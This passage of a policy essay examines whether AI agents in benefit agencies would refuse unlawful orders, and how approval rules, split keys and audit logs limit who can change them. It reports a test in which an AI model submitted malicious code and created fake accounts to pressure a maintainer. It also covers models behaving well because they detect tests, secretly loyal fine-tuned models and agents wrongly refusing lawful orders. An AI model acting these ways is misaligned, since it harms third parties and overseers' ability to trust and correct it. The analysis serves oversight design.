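A model may recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

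*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario. When researchers asked the model separately about attacking the project, it often answered that this would be harmful. But telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the original test "a severe form of dishonesty".

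This is a warning for an agency that plans to check its agents by asking them questions, although it was not a test of unlawful government orders and nobody had told the model to harm the maintainer. A model could explain correctly why refusing a whole town's claims is illegal, then refuse them one at a time when its instructions call for it. To check for this, the agency would have to give the agents the order in a realistic copy of its own system and count how many claims they refused.

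Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their output also more often stated that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may come from better training, and some from models behaving well because they detect a test. A law-following test before deployment, of the kind O'Keefe and his co-authors propose, would face the same uncertainty.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals in selected cases and leave the rest in place. If an agency had tested one of Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models only with orders favouring a politician other than the one it was loyal to, the agency would probably have concluded that the model's refusals worked.

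### Forty caseworkers and one model

The main objection to relying on AI refusals is that thousands of copies of one model are not thousands of independent consciences. Suppose the minister's order goes to 40 caseworkers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. On average two of them refuse, and the other 38 carry out the order. If the agency replaces the caseworkers with copies of one model, the result depends almost entirely on what that model does:

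| Who receives the order | Share of claims refused as ordered | Chance that somebody objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 caseworkers, each with a 5% chance of refusing | About 95% | About 87% |
| Copies of a model that reliably rejects the order | None | Certain |
| Copies of a model that reliably obeys it | All | None |

Caseworkers can influence one another's decisions, since they talk to one another and share a manager. Copies of the same model can behave differently, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. A model might therefore refuse to carry out the order in 5% of the claims. But the software could send those claims to another copy, and if that copy also refused 5% of them, the agents would have carried out the order in 99.75% of all claims. No caseworker would know that a copy had objected unless somebody received the logs and read them.

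The minister can also test an unlawful order on AI agents before issuing it. Officials who are asked to try out an order become witnesses to it, but when a model is tested, only the person running the trial sees the model refuse.

Using several companies' models would make the agents less alike, and Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from more than one supplier. The models may still share blind spots, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

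A good reply to this objection is that human courage is scattered and unpredictable. The German civil service that resisted Kapp mostly obeyed Hitler. If a developer publishes its rule on refusing and outsiders test it, the public can learn beforehand how the agents will respond to certain orders. The minister can learn this too, and may never give an order she knows will fail. A model that reliably refuses also protects every claimant in the town, whereas the two caseworkers who refuse protect about one in 20.

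Whoever sets an AI agent's weights controls whether it refuses unlawful orders. Publishing the rule that it should refuse helps outsiders notice if the agent stops following it, but does not prevent the developer from rewriting the rule. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's document leaves open how the company may amend it. An essay in Lawfare objects to calling the document a constitution, because a real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and Anthropic's document does not set out to do that.

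An AI agent's refusal of an unlawful order is most useful when the agency rents its model and the minister cannot easily replace it. To get around the refusal, she then needs help from the supplier as well as an administrator, and the supplier may say no.

### Software that overrules an elected government

AI agents that refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones by mistake. Suppose an agency's leaders give 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. The agents refuse nine of those 10, but also 2% of the 990 lawful orders, or about 20. About two thirds of their refusals would then block lawful orders. These numbers are hypothetical, but that share would be higher under a more honest government, because it would give fewer unlawful orders.

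Officials sometimes block lawful policies too, but a minister can argue with them or give the work to someone else in the office. If every agent uses the same model, one misreading of the law can stop a policy across the whole country on the day it takes effect. The minister could have the refusal removed, but a procedure for quickly removing mistaken refusals could also remove correct ones.

O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is a reason to train agents to follow the law rather than a company's values. In 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, after the company tried to make its images more varied, and many people concluded that AI developers were building their own politics into their products. Elected legislatures make the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. By this standard, Anthropic's rule on concentrating power is harder to defend,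 because "illegitimate" is broader than "illegal". A parliament might lawfully give a minister new powers, and Claude might still decline to help her use them. But the law alone is weak protection against a government that can change it. A legislature loyal to the minister could pass a statute that cuts off the town, and a strictly law-following agent would apply it unless a court struck it down.

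Developers can reduce mistaken refusals by training a model to refuse only when an order is clearly illegal. That would help lawful governments govern, but the model would also carry out illegal orders from a minister careful enough to disguise them.

When the law is unclear, an agent could carry out the order and report it to someone outside the minister's control. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could automatically alert Congress in appropriate cases and comply with court orders. With this design, the new threshold of "three quarters" would take effect, but a legislative committee would receive the old and new wording the same day, and a court could stop the change. The first month's 450 claimants might still lose their benefit for a while, but people would decide whether the change was lawful without having to wait for a caseworker willing to leak it.

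## How few people would have to agree, and how that number can be raised

An alert to a legislative committee arrives only after someone has changed the instructions. Whether anyone can make that change depends on who holds the control points and how many of those people must agree.

The table below compares the control points. D marks an entry based on a documented case, G one based on official guidance, and E an estimate. None of the documented cases comes from an agency that AI agents already run.

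| Control point | Typical holders | Smallest sufficient group | Who could block a change | How visible a change is | Time to undo it for new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and policy settings | About 5 administrators (E) | 1 at xAI, apparently (D) | Other approvers, if the software enforces approval (E) | Low, unless the agency publishes the text (E) | Minutes (E) |
| Bulk changes to records | A few technical staff (E) | About 3 at the Social Security Administration (D) | The office that runs the database (D) | High once people turn up at local offices (D) | About two months for the 6,231 people recorded as dead (D) |
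| Model weights | Unknown outside the supplier | 2 for access at Anthropic (D), probably more to release a changed model (E) | Colleagues who test and release the model (E) | Very low (D) | About a day, if the supplier kept the old version (E) |
| Update pipeline | A few release engineers (E) | 1 for XZ Utils, apparently (D) | The agency, unless updates install automatically (E) | Minutes for CrowdStrike's fault, weeks for the XZ backdoor (D) | About 24 hours for ChatGPT (D) |
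| Administrator credentials | 2 to 8 (G) | 1 (E) | Other administrators, usually only afterwards (E) | Low, if the same account can delete the logs (E) | Within a day for the Treasury's mistake (D) |
| Hosting | Unknown outside the host | 1 or 2 technicians (E) | The host's managers (E) | Immediate for a shutdown, very low for copying (E) | Hours after a deliberate shutdown (E), weeks after the Daejeon fire (D) |

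In the documented cases that give a number, between one and three people had to agree. The figure for the Social Security Administration includes the acting commissioner who gave the order. The other figures count only the people who used the control point, so including a minister who gave the order but had no account would add one to each.

The estimates are the weakest part of the table, and an agency may not know its own numbers until it counts.

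### Two thousand officials and five administrators

Suppose, for illustration, that an order needs the help of 2,000 officials, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or disclosing it, whatever the others do. The chance that all 2,000 comply in silence is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. If the order needs only five equally scrupulous administrators, the chance is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

The staff needed for some government work has already shrunk on this scale. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Project Maven, the US Defense Department's AI system for analysing video, now do what used to take 2,000. If each of the 20 had an independent 1% chance of objecting, there would be an 82% chance that none of them objected.

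Two in a billion is too low an estimate, because officials influence one another. If the 2,000 work in 20 offices, and everyone in an office follows the same manager or union, there are only 20 independent decisions, and the chance of silence is 82% again. Identical copies of one model would amount to a single decision, however many the agency ran. An agency that wants to know how well its staff protect claimants should therefore count the people or groups who decide independently, which may be far fewer than the number of staff.

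The 1% is also a guess. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used three exposed scandals to estimate how often people leak secrets: internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each scandal, Grimes took the number of people involved and the years before exposure, assumed that a leak had become at least as likely as not by then, and calculated the yearly probability that any one person would leak. The results ranged from about 4 in a million to 250 in a million, so even the highest is only a fortieth of 1%.

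At that highest rate, 2,000 officials would have a 61% chance of all keeping a secret for a year, and five administrators would have a 99.9% chance. At the lowest rate, even the 2,000 would have a 99% chance. The larger group is hundreds of times more likely to leak than the five are, but it would still probably keep the secret for the year.

Grimes meant his leak rates as minimums. For the surveillance programme he counted all 30,000 NSA employees, although most probably knew nothing about it, which lowers the rate per person. But his sample leaves out scandals that never became public, which biases the rates upward. The rates also cover only leaks, and officials probably refuse a blatant order more often than they leak it. For example, at least three people at the Social Security Administration objected to the false death entries, though others could go ahead without them.

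### Why more accounts can make an agency less safe

If 2,000 officials carry out an order, it needs the help of all of them. If AI agents carry it out and each administrator can act alone, it needs only one willing administrator, so handing out more administrator accounts does not raise the number of people who must agree.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that each holder has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse a control point. The chance that at least one is willing is 41% among five holders and 88% among twenty. If two of the five have to agree, the chance of finding enough willing people drops to 8%. With the same two-person rule among twenty holders, the chance is still 61%, and the agency would have to require five of the twenty to agree to bring it below 8%.

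Specialists in nuclear security have argued about a similar problem. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that a larger force is more likely to include someone working with the attackers, but pointed out that a very small force may have too few people for a two-person rule, which is routine in handling nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

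Sagan and Bunn also disagree about how much guards slack off when they can rely on one another. In Sagan's example, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn shows that if each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, a larger force does much better and never becomes worthless. No public data showed who was closer to the truth.

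Approvers can slack off in the same way. The first may sign an edit quickly because a second person will check it, and the second may skim it because the first has already signed. Suppose each of four colleagues signs half of all requests unread. A dishonest administrator who can choose whom to ask, and try another colleague after a refusal, has a 94% chance of getting a signature. If the software picks one colleague at random and records refusals, her chance falls to 50%.

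Bunn recommends measuring such effects with mock attacks, and an agency could do this cheaply. Once a month, an auditor could submit a harmful edit, such as a quiet change from "half" to "three quarters", and see whether the approvers catch it before it takes effect.

### Joint approval and its price

Requiring more approvals makes abuse harder but also slows honest changes. The next table assumes five approvers. Each has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the system and a 10% chance of being absent or unreasonably stubborn when an honest change comes up.

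| Approvals needed | Smallest blocking group | Chance that enough approvers would abuse it | Chance that an honest change stalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

On these assumptions, three of five is a sensible compromise. Requiring all five would give each of them a veto, including one who merely dislikes the elected government's policy.

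The NSA's experience suggests that such rules are easier to announce than to enforce. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor and one of the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators, gave journalists classified details of its surveillance programmes. The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013) reports that the agency's director, Keith Alexander, responded with a plan to cut the number of system administrators by about 90% by automating much of their work. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* reports that he also introduced a two-person rule for moving important data and entering server rooms, but said it would take time to spread because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

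Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General published an audit of seven of the NSA's 40 security measures. The agency had counted its system administrators and set up a new system of access levels. But it had only partly put the two-person rule into practice, and the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA also had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully installed the technology to monitor them. The inspector general blamed the lack of an overall strategy (Government Executive, 2017).

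A benefit agency has far fewer sites, so it should find a two-person rule easier to introduce. It should be more careful about copying the 90% cut in administrators. Alexander wanted the cut to reduce leaks, but it also leaves fewer people who can expose abuses. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists Snowden's leaks among the disclosures that led to reforms.

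Joint approval also takes staff time, which many agencies lack. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a very good system for managing risk, and that he also wanted continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended human oversight and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, where the person who gives it stays responsible.

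Rojas's objection is strongest against having a person review every decision. Reviewing 10,000 claims a month at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about 11 full-time staff. Approving changes to the system would take only 60 hours a month if the agency made 20 changes and three people spent an hour on each. An agency without the staff to check every claim could therefore still have several people check every change. Caseworkers would no longer see each file and have the chance to notice a mistake in it, so the agency might also review a small random sample of claims.

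Emergencies need a different rule. When ChatGPT became too agreeable, OpenAI edited its instructions late on a Sunday night, and finding three approvers could have prolonged the harm. The agency could let any one approver restore the last jointly approved version, but still require three to approve anything new. This is safer than letting one person switch the agents off, because a shutdown would leave every claimant unpaid.

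None of this helps if one administrator can still change the list of approvers alone.

### Splitting a key

An agency can use a cryptographic key to make that list harder to bypass. Its servers would accept new instructions only if signed with a particular private key, and several people would each hold a share of that key.

In a simple version, the secret key is the number 7, and software draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 at each step to the right. It gives each of five people a different point on the line. The first person's point has a height of 10, the second's 13, the third's 16, and so on. Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If the agency wants to require three people, the software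 uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that stops a holder from narrowing down the key. Some also let the holders produce a signature together without assembling the whole key on one computer, where an administrator might copy it. ICANN, which co-ordinates the internet's domain names, already divides control in this way. At least three of seven appointed volunteers must take part before it can use the key that signs the top level of the domain name system.

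If a signing key is split among five people and three of them have to sign, the agency can no longer change its own instructions once three people lose their shares. Splitting the key doesn't help if an administrator can replace the program that checks signatures. The agency would need protected hardware or a separate host to make sure the right program is running.

### Separate hosts, auditors and suppliers

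A second host can do that checking without receiving any claims. It only needs to compare the digital fingerprints of the software and instructions on the working servers with those of the approved versions. The second host's technicians therefore don't get access to everyone's files, though the agency still has to pay them.

The same host could keep a tamper-evident log. For each new entry, software computes a fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If an outside auditor receives the latest fingerprint each hour, an administrator cannot rewrite anything older without the auditor noticing. Public logs of website certificates use the same idea, and major browsers reject most new certificates that are missing from them. Such a log costs little to run, but it cannot stop an edit, and it helps only if somebody reads it.

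An ordinary log also misses what the agent never saw. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) suggests recording exclusions too, so that for each welfare decision the system lists the data it used, the data it found but left out or cut short, and a standard reason for each omission. An auditor could then discover that the warehouse worker's agent had stopped consulting payroll records. However, the record can show an omission only if it includes every database the agency could have searched, and somebody could leave one off that list too.

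Niu also wants the people who judge whether a system is safe to be independent of those who try to improve its performance, and to have the power to block a release. Records should show this independence, for example by listing releases that they delayed or stopped. This is a useful test for a benefit agency, because an approval board that has never rejected anything may have received nothing that needed rejecting, or it may be approving everything without scrutiny.

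Publishing the AI agents' instructions brings in far more reviewers than an agency could hire, especially if the agency publishes each edit a week before it takes effect. Claimants' lawyers could then ask a court to stop a change before anyone loses money. But an honest correction would also have to wait a week, and fraudsters would get the same notice.

Using several suppliers helps protect against a tampered model. The agency could have a second company's model decide a random 500 of its 10,000 monthly claims. If the two models disagreed on 4% of them, a caseworker would have 20 files to examine, and she might notice that most came from one town. The agency would have to pay for and test both models, and they may share some faults. The comparison also can't reveal a change to the instructions, such as from "half" to "three quarters", because both models would receive the same instructions.

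### When one leader appoints every approver

All these measures depend on the number of people who must agree, but a minister may be able to choose those people. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance of finding three willing approvers was 0.9%. If the minister can replace three of the five with loyal supporters, the chance is close to 100%, even though the written rule hasn't changed. An agency should therefore ask how many approvers any one person can appoint or dismiss.

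One remedy is to have different institutions choose the signatories. An edit might need one signature from the ministry, one from the national audit office and one from an appointee of the appeals tribunal. The minister would then have to persuade two bodies she does not control. But this would give unelected outsiders power over an elected government's policy. Their role could be limited to confirming that the edit has a legal basis and that its effect on past claims is public, and to referring a doubtful edit to a court within a week.

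Rozenshtein doubts that such reforms would survive in Washington. A president can veto limits on presidential power, interpret a law narrowly, or classify the details of a system. Agencies may capture the inspectors general who oversee them, and human approval may become a formality. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether inspectors general can know enough about the executive branch while staying independent of the president, now that the Supreme Court increasingly favours presidential control.

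Forethought agrees that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects safeguards to help, partly because a leader cannot remove all of them alone. For instance, a supplier can enforce its terms of service through the technology itself. Leaders may also never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity.

This second argument is persuasive, especially for modest abuses. A minister who can quietly change a threshold may do it on a whim. If she first has to replace the auditor's representative, she has to explain why, and journalists can report the change before any claimant loses money. The delay would do little to stop a leader who no longer cares what journalists report.

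### What a new government inherits

Safeguards can outlast the government that built them and then help a successor with different aims. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) shows how this could happen. An AI model's output is uncertain, so agencies surround it with thresholds, exception rules and standard reasons that turn each result into a pass or a flag. These checks have to give stable answers to be defensible. Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what triggers scrutiny the "alignment surface". A new government inherits this boundary along with the agency, and its officials can study it from inside.

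A minister who wants to use the rules against her opponents no longer has to persuade many officials to apply those rules selectively. She can submit a draft instruction to the automated checks, read the objection, and reword the draft until it passes. Because she picks areas where the law is unclear, the version that passes is arguably legal.

Peterson expresses this as a search. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt passes the check, does serious damage and lasts long enough to matter. If the minister can make *M* attempts at each of *N* review points, and the attempts are independent, her chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*MN*). Suppose *q* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration:

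| Attempts per review point | Review points | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 39% |
| 50 | 5 | 92% |
| 5 | 5 | 22% |

She has more places to try when more agencies use the same kind of system. Peterson adds that the danger may be greater than this formula implies, because a wording that works at one agency may work at others with similar checks.

Based on the model, three safeguards may help. The government can limit how many drafts political leaders may submit, separate the people who test a rule from those who put it into operation, and make harmful decisions faster to reverse. If faster appeals halved *q*, the 92% in the table would fall to 71%.

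Peterson also finds that more standardisation can at first reduce the danger and later increase it. The first rules and records make blatant abuse easy to detect. Further rounds add less protection and make the checks more predictable to anyone who wants to get around them. Reforms often combine better records for overseers, which always reduce the risk in Peterson's model, with a more uniform and reusable pass mark, which increases it.

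A minister's staff could also test different wordings of an instruction on old claims until they found one that gave the result they wanted. An independent unit could run those tests instead and log every rejected draft. A court that saw forty rejected drafts could work out what the minister had been trying to do.

Undoing automation is harder than slowing it down. In Peterson's model, a budget crisis can push a government to automate faster than it builds safeguards. After the crisis, later governments may remove only part of the system, because rebuilding the rest costs more than they expect to gain. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers would clearly face this problem.

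Peterson presents a formal model, not evidence that any government has done this. The result also depends on how much legal ambiguity remains. If rules become clearer fast enough, the minister has fewer ambiguities to search and the danger may not grow. Researchers could test one of Peterson's predictions after a change of government by checking whether disputed decisions that passed every procedural check became more common in heavily automated agencies.

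### Who would gain control

If fewer people have to agree, somebody should gain power, but writers on the subject disagree about who it would be.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to benefit the elected head of government. They call AI, as companies now develop it, "a centralizing technology", because one institution can control data centres and model weights more easily than it can control the skills of millions of people. They think the executive branch is better placed to use it than Congress, whose members must first agree among themselves. Rozenshtein's account of nearly three million federal employees, whom no president has been able to supervise, also suggests that a president would benefit.

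Niu thinks a leader may keep her title while power passes to whatever controls the information she receives. The article takes its examples from imperial China. Late in the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse, then punished the officials who said it was a deer. After that, few people would tell the emperor the truth. Under the Tang, the eunuchs who carried urgent documents came to decide which ones the emperor saw first. Ming secretaries attached a draft reply to each report, and emperors with too much to read usually approved it.

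Niu sees all three problems in modern AI: models that tell users what they want to hear, search systems that select which documents count as relevant, and fluent drafts that are easier to sign than to check. Today's "chancellor" would often be a system rather than a person, but somebody still maintains that system and could use it as the eunuchs used the post. The single presidential model that DiNapoli imagines has this problem, because whoever configured it could decide what reached the president's desk.

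The statistical evidence for Niu's view is weak. Niu compared ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that when a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points. That result is only marginally significant, and a stronger one is based on just six countries. The database also covers failures outside government. Niu acknowledges that the results could reflect either fewer failures or failures that remain hidden.

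A third possibility is that nobody gains control. The Washington Examiner opinion column *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) describes automation as a threat to the president's campaign against the bureaucracy. It counts 3,611 uses of AI in the federal government's inventory, including 445 that agencies classify as high-impact because they can affect a decision with legal or material consequences for a citizen. These numbers show how widely agencies use AI, but not that anyone has lost control of it. The worry is still reasonable, given the Dutch computer systems whose rules even experts could barely trace and Peterson's argument about incomplete repairs.

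Who gains control probably depends on how easily a leader can check the decision. She can confirm that a threshold has changed from "half" to "three quarters" by asking for one line of text, so she is likely to gain control over choices like that. She would have more trouble telling whether a summary of 10,000 claims leaves out something important, so the people who run the system gain control over that kind of work. They may also invoke the leader's authority, as a DOGE employee did in the humanities grants case when he cited White House pressure that did not exist.

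An elected leader has a selfish reason to accept joint approval and independent auditors. A minister whose five administrators can each change the agents' instructions alone has to trust all five. If three must agree and an outside auditor receives the log, she gives up some freedom to change policy overnight, but no single administrator can change it without her knowledge.
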